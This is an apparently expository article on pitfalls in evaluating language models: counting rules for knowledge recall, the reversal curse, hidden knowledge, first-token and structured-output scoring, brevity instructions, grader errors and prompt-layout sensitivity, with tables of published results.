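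Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 have no reasoning mode, so the researchers replaced their answer-only instruction with "Think step by step" and asked for the answer at the end. This helped less than the reasoning modes did in other models. The previous section's figure of 40–65% for stored facts recovered by reasoning applies only to models with a reasoning mode. Based on the published profiles, the figure is about 34% for GPT-4.1 and 21% for Gemma 3 27B. Writing out the steps made Gemma 3 models from 4B upwards more likely to answer correctly at least once, but less likely to answer correctly consistently.

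It is unclear whether reasoning was fully disabled for Gemini 3 Pro's no-reasoning results. The researchers say they set the reasoning budget or effort to zero, but Greenblatt reported that users can't switch reasoning off on this model. The researchers worked at Google, so they may have had access that other users lack. If some reasoning remained, the model's direct recall is lower than the table suggests.

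### How much of the gap comes from the counting rules

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two context tasks, but as known only if it passes all four open questions. These definitions would create a gap even if context made no difference. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, independent of its other results. Its chance of passing at least one context task is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, but its chance of passing all four open questions is only 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The study would then report that the model encodes 99% of facts and fails to recall about a third of them. These invented figures are close to the real ones for the best models.

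Real results are not fully independent, because a model that knows a lot about Oasis will tend to pass all the questions about the band. If they were independent, GPT-5's encoding rate of 95.3% would imply a 78% chance of passing a single question, and it would know only 38% of the facts, rather than the 62% it actually knows. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates the effect of the counting rules, but the rules still have an effect.

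Of the facts it encodes, GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% and both reversed questions for 74%. It passes all four for about 65%, calculated from the published profiles. This figure would be 74% if GPT-5 also failed in reverse on every fact it failed in the direct form, and about 61% if failures in the two directions were unrelated. GPT-5 therefore mostly fails on different facts in each direction. A tester who asked only direct questions would conclude that it can't recall 17% of the facts it encodes, while the paper's definition gives 35%.

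Both figures are reasonable, but they measure different things. The 35% applies if recalling a fact means being able to use it in either direction. The 17% is a fairer comparison with the context tasks, where the answer is also the later item. It may still be too high, because the model has to pass both direct questions but only one of the context tasks.

Random variation between replies can have the same effect. If each reply has a 70% chance of being correct, the model passes any one question about 81% of the time, at least one context task 96% of the time, and all four open questions only 42% of the time. A fact may therefore count as a recall failure even though the model answers each question about it correctly most of the time.

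#### What the robustness checks cover

None of the checks in the appendices applies the same rule to both sides. The researchers could have counted a fact as encoded only if the model passed both context tasks, or as known if it passed any of the open questions. Their other checks leave the problem partly or wholly open:

- They raised the pass mark from 0.5 to as much as 0.99, and the best models still encoded nearly all the facts. This is good evidence that the models stored them. But the share of recall failures also grew with a stricter pass mark, which the all-of-four rule would cause anyway.
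- They compared the two wordings of each question in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in pass rates. Equal pass rates do not show that the model passes on the same facts. If it passes 80% of the questions in each wording, it could pass both for anything from 60% to 80% of the facts.
- They showed that eight replies are enough to estimate the pass rate for one type of question to within about half a percentage point. This does not show how often failures on different questions coincide.
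- They compared a Gemini grader with a GPT-5 grader on 4,160 replies. The two agreed on 98.2%, so the choice of grader is unlikely to matter much.

The evidence that the best models have stored nearly all these facts is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many they can't recall.

#### The recovery figures

The same problem affects the share of facts that reasoning recovers. The researchers retested the facts that the model had failed without reasoning, this time with reasoning. Some would have passed a second round without reasoning too. In the example above, where each reply has a 70% chance of being correct, 42% of the failed facts would pass the next time. A second round without reasoning would show how much of the 40–65% recovery rate is due to chance.

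Reasoning does help, though. On models with a reasoning mode, it raised both the share of questions answered correctly at least once and the share answered correctly consistently. These figures cover all the questions, not only those the model had failed before, so retesting can't explain the gains.

### Rare facts

Language models do worse on rare facts, and researchers have often attributed this to a failure to store them. To test this, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model has stored most rare facts but has difficulty accessing them.

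The counting rules could produce a similar pattern. If a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about a popular fact and an 80% chance for a rare one, and the results are independent, it will be counted as encoding 99% of the popular facts and 96% of the rare ones, and as knowing 66% of the popular facts and 41% of the rare ones. A 10-point gap on single questions thus becomes a 3-point gap in encoding and a 25-point gap in recall. The high encoding rate for rare facts is still informative, but a larger gap in recall than in encoding does not prove that rare facts are especially hard to access.

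Reasoning improved recall more for rare facts than for popular ones, reducing the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. However, the rare facts had more room for improvement.

### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness related to WikiProfile's reversed questions. Models that had learned "A is B" could not then say that "B is A". Mikita Balesni, who later studied two-hop questions, was one of the weakness's two discoverers.

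According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 invented the celebrities' names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that the model being tested could not already know the connection. They then trained the model on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given only the description, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words. Balesni and colleagues found much the same in their two-hop tests.

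Part of the cause seems to be how models learn from text. Most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains them to predict the rest of the sentence from the name, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared such a model, Llama, with GLM, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text. GLM got about 80% on one reversed task and Llama got 0%. Fine-tuning Llama differently raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

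More data does not remove the problem, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, therefore trained models on each text both in its normal order and in reverse, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversed questions than models trained in the usual way.

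#### Reversed questions with and without options

The effect in WikiProfile is much milder. Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed, but GPT-5 still recalled 74%, compared with 82.9% for direct questions. This is probably partly because the facts are real. Some texts about Oasis mention the Boardwalk and vice versa, so a model can learn the connection in both directions.

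Selecting facts with the encoding test could bias this comparison towards facts with easy direct questions, because the test's context tasks have the same answers as those questions. Reversed questions remained harder when the researchers included all the facts, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people. Reasoning narrowed the gap for GPT-5 from 9 points to 2.

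When the questions had four options, the reversed ones were no longer harder. They were easier than the direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the connection in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it in reverse.

A simpler explanation is that the model can take each band in the options, including Oasis, recall where it first played, and pick the one that matches the club. This requires only the connection from band to club, because the options supply the name that the model could not produce. The multiple-choice results therefore show that the models have some of the relevant knowledge, but not that they have learned the connection in reverse.

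A model appears to have a reversal problem when it has to produce the answer but not when it only has to choose it, so a benchmark with only multiple-choice questions would miss this weakness.

### Knowledge visible only inside the model

A model can sometimes recognise an answer that it never produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measured this by having a model score correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Their measure of knowledge is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A question with two correct answers and three incorrect ones gives six pairs, so a model that orders five of them correctly scores 5/6, or 0.83.

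The researchers calculated this measure in two ways. For external knowledge, the scores come from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives to an answer. For internal knowledge, they come from the classifier described in the previous section. If the internal measure is higher, the difference is hidden knowledge.

All the tested models had some hidden knowledge, though the amount varied. In the extreme cases, the classifier ranked the correct answer first but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts, so drawing more samples is not a practical way to find it.

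*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests another interpretation. A model may fail to give an answer because the question differs too much from the text in which it learned the fact, and the right prompt or context may bring it out. In that case the tester used the wrong prompt, and the knowledge is not hidden in any deep sense. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on *Inside-Out*, and they describe the two studies as complementary.

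The WikiProfile results support this view for many facts, since models often gave an answer in context that they could not give without it. They do not show that it applies to the extreme cases in *Inside-Out*, where a model never gave the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. A model that fails an open question in WikiProfile may still answer correctly in up to half of its replies.

#### Supplying the first token of the answer

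Starting an answer for a model can help the model produce it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, prefilled the reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. For the Oasis question, that token might be "Board". They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and counted only answers of at least two tokens so that the prefill was never the whole answer.

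Prefilling the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers on English questions, depending on the model. Prefilling a random token lowered accuracy. In a check on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a general opening phrase that revealed none of the answer left it unchanged. The benefit therefore came from the token's content rather than from prefilling itself.

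Such a token is a strong hint, since "Board" rules out nearly every other club in Manchester. Sok and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat a corrected answer as proof that the model had stored the fact. They also compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and had equal probability under the model. The models continued the correct tokens more confidently, which suggests that the models recognised them.

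The models could rarely use this recognition on their own. Trying different first characters without using the correct answer improved accuracy little, because the models ranked their own wrong openings higher. A prompt that brings out the answer may therefore exist, but a tester may need to know the answer to write that prompt.

Context from Wikipedia is a fairer aid, because it doesn't include any part of the answer. Researchers could add such context to the *Inside-Out* questions for which the classifier ranked the correct answer first but the model never produced it. If the model then answered correctly, this would be evidence that it had only needed a better prompt. Neither study reports such a test.

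## Forced letters, short answers and required output structures

Many tests restrict the form of the answer so that a program can grade it. The model may have to give a letter, a number, a few words or a data structure with named fields. Such a restriction can leave the model too little room to reason, and can make the grader miss correct answers.

### Multiple choice and the first token

A multiple-choice question lists its possible answers, so it tests recognition more than recall. Testers can let the model write a reply and read its choice from that, or they can use first-token scoring. In first-token scoring, the tester runs the model once on the prompt, compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and counts the most likely letter as the answer. This takes little compute and leaves the model no room to write out steps before answering.

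The method assumes that the model is about to write a letter. Chat models often start with a word such as "Sure" instead. If "Sure" has a probability of 95%, the comparison between letters depends on the remaining 5%, which may be a poor guide to the answer the model would have given. An "A" may also be the first word of a sentence that chooses C.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two methods disagree for six open chat models that are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows their results on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, when the prompts told the models to "only give a single letter".

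| Model | Questions where the methods disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Two methods can produce similar scores even when they disagree on many questions. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the methods gave different answers on 15.1% of the questions, but accuracy differed by only 0.8 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

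The researchers also used 414 survey questions about public issues, which have no correct answer. The disagreement reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B on these questions, partly because the model often refused to give an opinion. One version of the prompt showed the expected layout with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C". Under first-token scoring, Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time with this prompt, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable when the prompt changed. For Mistral, however, the two methods were about equally stable, because its first token usually matched its written answer.

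Written answers are closer to what a user would see, but they are not always a better measure of what a model knows. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so it failed that subject when graded on its written replies, while first-token scoring still assigned it an answer to each question. A written reply may also include reasoning before the answer letter.

#### A prefill before the letter

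A prefill makes a letter the natural next token. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then used first-token scoring. They tested eight open models on 14 benchmarks and compared the prefill with an added instruction in the prompt. The table shows four of the models.

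| Model | MMLU, plain | MMLU, with instruction | MMLU, with prefill | Average gain from prefill, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 25.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% | 6.0 points |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 3.0 points |
| Qwen 2 7B | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 2.4 points |

Gemma 2's plain score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, although the model could evidently answer many of the questions. The instruction raised Gemma 2's score but lowered Mistral Nemo's. The prefill raised the average score of all eight models, though not every individual score. According to Cappelletti and colleagues, prefilled first-token scores often match those from full written answers.

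The prefill still forces an immediate answer. On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, the eight models scored only 24% to 45% even with the prefill, probably because they had to do the whole calculation in one pass.

### Field order in structured output

Software often needs a model's answer in a fixed structure, most commonly JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. A tester can ask for the structure in the prompt or enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

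Here are two structures for the Imagine question:

```
{"answer": "...", "reasoning": "..."}
{"reasoning": "...", "answer": "..."}
```

In the first structure, the model has to name Yoko Ono before it writes anything else of substance, so the reasoning that follows can justify the answer but not change it. The second structure requires the same information, but the model can first write that John Lennon performed the song, then use his name to find the answer. The order matters less for a model in reasoning mode, which can work out the answer before it starts on either structure.

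Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues started a dispute about structured output in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?* They compared free text with prompts that asked for a format and with JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON. Models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to follow a format, and stricter formats generally did more harm. Performance on classification tasks fell less and sometimes improved. Field order explains at least one of the losses, on a task about the last letters of words, where GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning.

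The company .txt, which sells structured-generation tools, published a reply called *Say What You Mean* later that year. It objected that the study had used different prompts for structured and free answers, and that the structured prompts gave the model too little information about the expected output. In its own tests with revised prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with structured output on three reasoning tasks. The company has a commercial interest in this result, but its objection is reasonable, because comparing formats with different prompts can't isolate the effect of the format.

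### Structured output in newer models

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Their example structures put the reasoning before the answer, so the order of the fields is unlikely to explain the losses in accuracy. The table shows average accuracy for eight of the models with reasoning mode off, and the change in percentage points.

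| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

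Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the loss in open models comes from asking for a format, and little from enforcing it. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it when the prompt only asked for the format. For OLMo 3.1 32B, however, enforcing the format caused a larger loss on average than asking for it.

GPT-5.4-nano is a larger exception. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem, and never did the calculation. With one prompt, it scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%. The researchers suspect that the newer model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

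#### Shorter and longer reasoning

Asking for a specific format may make answers less accurate by shortening the reasoning. In the open models, 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free reply to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones least often when the two replies were about the same length, and more than 40% of the time when the lengths differed most.

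This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers collected one reply per question at temperature 1, so the model would have gotten some of the questions it answered correctly wrong in a second free reply too. Hard questions may also produce both longer replies and less stable answers.

A required structure can also make a model reason more. On the logic puzzles, 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's free replies were guesses without any reasoning, and a mandatory reasoning field prevented these. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast also did better on the puzzles with a structure, by up to about 13 points. Here the reasoning field worked much like an instruction to think step by step. A tester who adds such a field to make grading easier may therefore also raise the score.

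Models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they could answer freely first and put the answer into the required structure in a second request. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened two. Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher on the science questions this way than with free text alone. Reformatting should not correct a wrong answer, so the model may have continued to work on the question in the second request.

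A theoretical result also supports leaving room for reasoning. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Debangshu Banerjee and others that if a transformer's output grammar is finite and has no place for reasoning, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰, the same limit that applies to models with filler text.

#### The dispute over capable models

Newer commercial models lost little or nothing in this study when the software did not enforce the format. In the single-author preprint *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that these models only seem immune because the tasks were too easy. Fan's main test used 100 hard competition problems. In one prompt, Fan asked the model to think step by step, and in another to fill in a long JSON structure with fields for the known values, the approach and checked steps. In a third, Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose to show whether any loss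 came from the long instructions or the format.

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's test, but in the tests by Lee and colleagues its mathematics score rose by about one point when the prompt asked for JSON. The most likely reason for the difference is the length of the output. Lee and colleagues used a simple structure and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan's structure required much more text, and Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to replies that hit the token limit. The loss is therefore weak evidence about whether JSON interferes with reasoning.

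GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for interference, because it still lost 28 points with four times the token limit and no replies cut off. The amount of structure mattered more than the use of JSON. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% with free reasoning, 51% in a JSON mode with no required fields, and 34% with the long structure. It scored 10% when it had to reply through a function call. When the function call was optional, it used one for 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%.

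Fan also had the models reason in ordinary language before producing the JSON. This raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%.

To test a stronger model, Fan gave Claude Opus 4.7 133 problems from the AIME competition. Its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to answer in JSON. The difference is seven problems, which is not much evidence about strong models in general.

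The dispute has narrowed since 2024. Both 2026 studies find that some commercial models can use JSON without a measurable loss, and that letting a model reason first prevents most of the harm in weaker ones. It remains unclear whether JSON lowers the strongest models' accuracy on problems near the limit of their ability. There is also some doubt about the earlier findings because, according to Fan, a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

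### Instructions to be brief

Asking for a short answer restricts a model's output less than requiring a JSON structure, but it can still increase factual errors. Giskard, a French company that tests AI models, found in its 2025 Phare benchmark that most of the models it tested became less reliable when the instructions asked for concise answers. In the worst case, resistance to giving false information fell by 20%.

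Brevity could cause such errors by removing the written steps the model needs to find the answer. It could also cause a model that can produce the answer to leave out a correction that the question requires.

#### Lost reasoning

The first problem is clearest under a strict token limit. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-32B to give only the final answer to mathematics problems, inside a LaTeX box. They tried three limits on 500 problems from each of five difficulty levels. The model often began to reason anyway, and the limit cut it off.

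| Token limit | Accuracy, easiest level | Accuracy, hardest level | Hardest level, replies without a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63.2% | 5.6% | 75.2% |
| 512 | 71.4% | 15.4% | 61.6% |
| 1,024 | 71.6% | 37.0% | 34.6% |

Another result helps separate the effect of cut-off answers from that of missing reasoning. When the researchers made the model skip or repeat some of its layers, it answered straight away much more often. With 50 tokens, only 16.2% of the altered model's replies to the hardest problems lacked a box, but its accuracy was just 12.6%. Missing reasoning therefore probably explains most of the gap between 12.6% and 37.0%, though the alteration may also have made the model less capable.

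With 1,024 tokens, the model can reason before it answers, so the 5.6% and the 37.0% measure different abilities. The 37.0% is therefore not a corrected version of the 5.6%.

#### Lost room for a correction

The second problem arises with questions that contain a false premise, such as "Briefly, why did Japan win the Second World War?" A model can recall that Japan lost without a chain of thought, but it must also reject the premise, and it may treat the correction as extra detail that the instruction rules out.

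A required output structure can make it impossible to correct a false premise in a question. If the only field is for the year of Japan's victory and accepts only a number, there is nowhere to write that there was no victory. A short reply can still contain a correction, such as "It didn't."

Testers could separate the two problems by letting a model reason before it gives a brief reply. If the extra errors disappear, the model probably needed the reasoning. If the model notes the false premise in its reasoning but accepts it in the reply, the error comes from restricting the reply. Tests of factual recall should also report results on questions with false premises separately, because those questions measure a model's willingness to contradict the user as well as its knowledge.

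### Correct answers that the grader misses

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, but 15 of those answers lack the box that the grading program requires. The program counts those 15 as wrong and reports a score of 45%. Leaving them out gives 45 out of 85, or 53%, which is still too low. If unboxed answers count as wrong, a second model with 50 correct answers, all boxed, would score 5 points higher than the first despite answering ten fewer questions correctly.

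This kind of error affected Lee and colleagues' study of structured output. Their first grading program for mathematics rejected "10%" when the reference answer was "10", and "864" when the reference was "864 in²". Such mistakes were more common with structured replies. In 10.5% of all Markdown replies, the program marked the answer wrong or failed to read it, but a second grader, GPT-5.4-nano, accepted it. The figure for free text was 3.3%. When the researchers switched to the second grader, the average loss from structured output on the mathematics benchmark fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the grading.

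#### Six prompts on six models

Westerhoff and colleagues found larger failures when they tried to reproduce a method from *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* by Li, Li and Zhou (2026). The original prompt required only the final answer, "formatted strictly as \boxed{ANSWER}", and the output limit was 50 tokens. Some models put the word "ANSWER" in the box instead of an answer. Others reached the token limit before they wrote a box.

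The researchers therefore tested six prompts on six models, with 10,000 mathematics problems for each combination of prompt and model. One prompt kept the original wording and added a single solved example, "What is 1+1?", with the answer 2 in a box. The table compares this prompt with the original.

| Model | Original prompt, accuracy | Original, no box | Original, copied template | With example, accuracy | With example, no box |
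|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 16.3% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 19.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7% | 42.6% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5% | 98.2% | 0.2% | 34.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.4% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 19.2% | 0.0% |

With the original prompt, Qwen3-32B seemed far worse at mathematics than Llama 3.2 3B, which is about a tenth of its size. Adding the "1+1" example reversed the order. Since that example can't teach a model to solve competition problems, it must have helped by showing what the reply should look like. The ten examples probably helped Qwen3.5-397B on multiplication in the same way.

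Leaving out unreadable replies would have overstated Qwen3-8B's ability. It got about 40% right on the problems where it gave a real answer in a box. With the example, nearly all its replies were readable, and it scored 33.7%. The model probably copied the template more often on problems it found hard.

The other four prompts used the chat format, with different wording. In two of them, the researchers began the reply for the model, and every answer from all six models then had a box. Qwen3-32B did best, at 51.4%, when the example appeared as an earlier turn in the chat. In a separate test on 200 problems, the model scored 1.0% when the researchers put the table's version of the example into a chat message and 40.0% when they used the same text outside the chat format. An example may stop working when a tester moves it to another part of the prompt.

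#### Format repair mistaken for better reasoning

These failures changed the conclusion about the method. Li and colleagues had trained a small network, called a router, to choose which layers a model should skip or repeat for each question, and reported that this improved accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues used the original prompt and search method and found a gain only for the two models whose answers often had format errors, because the router made more of their answers readable. Skipping and repeating the same layers for every question worked better than the router, and neither approach helped any model once the prompt included the example.

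They found a similar problem with multiple choice. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they scored Qwen3-8B by the probabilities of the option letters and searched for layer changes that corrected its wrong answers. When they shuffled the options, the altered model did worse on these questions than the original. Many of the changes had only made the model favour the letter that was correct before the shuffle.

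## Separators, labels and other details of layout

Many formatting choices, unlike requiring a letter or JSON structure, change neither the question nor the permitted answer. Examples include whether a colon follows the word "Answer" and which character separates the solved examples. These choices can change a score by several points, and occasionally by dozens, though most readers would not notice them and researchers rarely report them.

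### FormatSpread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread to measure this. It uses a grammar, a set of rules that generates formats with the same meaning. Take this format:

```
Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>
```

One prompt format has two fields joined by "||". Each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (a colon and a space) and a slot for text. A grammar that generates variants of this format can replace the separators and the joining characters, put the descriptors in capitals, and label a list of options with letters, digits or Roman numerals. It never replaces a descriptor with another word, so "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". Rules exclude layouts that nobody would write, such as one with a line break inside each field but none between the fields.

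FormatSpread tests the model with a random sample of these formats. The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. Sclar and colleagues ran ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, always with the same solved examples in the same order.

The best-known result is a spread of 76 points between the best and worst formats for LLaMA-2-13B, an extreme case from a 2023 model that is now mainly of historical interest. The median spread was 7.5 points. But testing ten formats gives only a lower bound, since adding formats can only widen the range. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B reached a spread of 87.6 points on one task, and GPT-3.5 reached 56.2, with a median of 6.4.

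One task asked which of four types of stereotype a passage contained. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The researchers scored the model by which valid answer it gave the highest probability, so unreadable replies can't explain the difference. Guessing would give 25% if the four types were about equally common, so with the colons the model must have consistently preferred wrong labels.

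It is hard to predict which format will do well. Sclar and colleagues examined chains of three formats, each one small change from the last. If similar formats had similar scores, accuracy should often rise or fall steadily along a chain. It did so in 32% to 34% of chains, about the 33% expected from random order. A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least that much under a different format about 14% of the time.

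### The character between solved examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character separating the solved examples, trying 30 options such as a comma, a hash sign and a new line. They put the examples and the question in a single user message. The table shows the results on MMLU.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread in points |
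|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (new line) | 33.7% (&) | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 46 |

The researchers could make any of the models they ranked come first by choosing the separator. The larger Llama model was not clearly more stable than the smaller one, since its spread was slightly narrower on MMLU but wider on CommonsenseQA, at 40 points compared with 29.

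GPT-4o's low score with "?" as the separator is an outlier, since its average over all separators was 69.3%. The model can answer most of these questions, so the low score does not reflect missing knowledge. Each solved example presumably ends in something like "Answer: B?", which may lead the model to reply in a form that the grader can't read. The main results give only accuracy, so they do not show how often this happened. Unreadable replies may have been common in the smaller models too, since Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B scored well above their best results here when Cappelletti and colleagues prefilled the reply.

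Su and colleagues tried two remedies. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on conversations with varied separators did not help, possibly because the training data contained no solved examples. Adding a line that named the separator worked better, raising Qwen2.5's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9% and Llama 3.1 8B's average on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%. Because these figures are averages, they don't show whether the spread between separators narrowed. The line also described the content as multiple-choice questions with answers, which may have helped by itself. New lines and exclamation marks did well across the models, so testers who want a simple default could use either.

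### One benchmark, three programs

In 2023, different programs for running MMLU gave the same model very different scores. Meta had reported about 63% for the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, but a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, showed about 49%. Hugging Face's investigation, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, published that June, compared the original MMLU code, Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used. The first two gave about 64% and the third about 49%.

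The prompts differed only slightly. The original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject of the questions, but the Harness left that line out. HELM and the Harness wrote "Question:" before each question, and the Harness also put "Choices:" before the options.

The scoring differed more:

- The original code used first-token scoring on the four letters.
- HELM took the text the model actually produced, so the model failed if it began with anything other than the right letter.
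- The Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter together with the text of the option.

The prompt and the scoring changed together, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributed. Scoring was probably the main cause, because the original code and HELM also used slightly different prompts and their results still agreed. Whole-answer scoring depends on the probability the model assigns to the wording of each option, which has little to do with choosing a letter. The Harness later switched to comparing letters.

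Layout alone can also change scores on MMLU. Sclar and colleagues cite a post by the researcher Armen Aghajanyan, who saw an internal model's score rise by 6 to 10 points when the options were labelled "(A)" instead of "A".

### A ranking that depends on the summary

The invented scores below show how such shifts affect a comparison. Each model answers the same 100 questions under five layouts.

| Layout | Model A | Model B | Leader |
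|---|---|---|---|
| "Question:" and "Answer:" on separate lines | 72 | 68 | A |
| The same in capitals | 70 | 69 | A |
| Double colons after the labels | 71 | 67 | A |
| Options labelled (A) instead of A | 66 | 70 | B |
| Examples separated by # | 51 | 66 | B |
| Average | 66 | 68 | B |

A paper that used only the first layout would report that model A is better by four points, and one that used only the last would report that model B is better by 15. Model A scores higher under most of the layouts and has the highest single score, but model B has the better average and the better worst case.

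Suppose the scoring program could not read 25 of A's replies in the last row, and a person checking them finds 18 correct answers. A's score in that row rises from 51 to 69, its average rises to 69.6, and A leads overall. But if every reply to the "(A)" layout was readable, B still leads there, because the change in labels altered A's choices. Researchers disagree about whether unreadable replies or altered choices are more common in practice.

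### Unstable models or rigid scoring

Sclar and colleagues treat the variation as a weakness of the models. A model that understands a task should perform equally well with or without a colon in the prompt, and users will write prompts in many layouts. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the variation comes from scoring methods that miss correct answers.

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored most of the benchmarks in two ways. The first used rigid methods, which compared the probabilities of the options or matched text by rule. On one benchmark, the rule gave "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference was "50 years". The second used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each written reply matched the reference.

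Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% with rigid scoring, and the standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge. Twelve scores with that range can't have such a small standard deviation, so the figure may be a slip for 1.7.)

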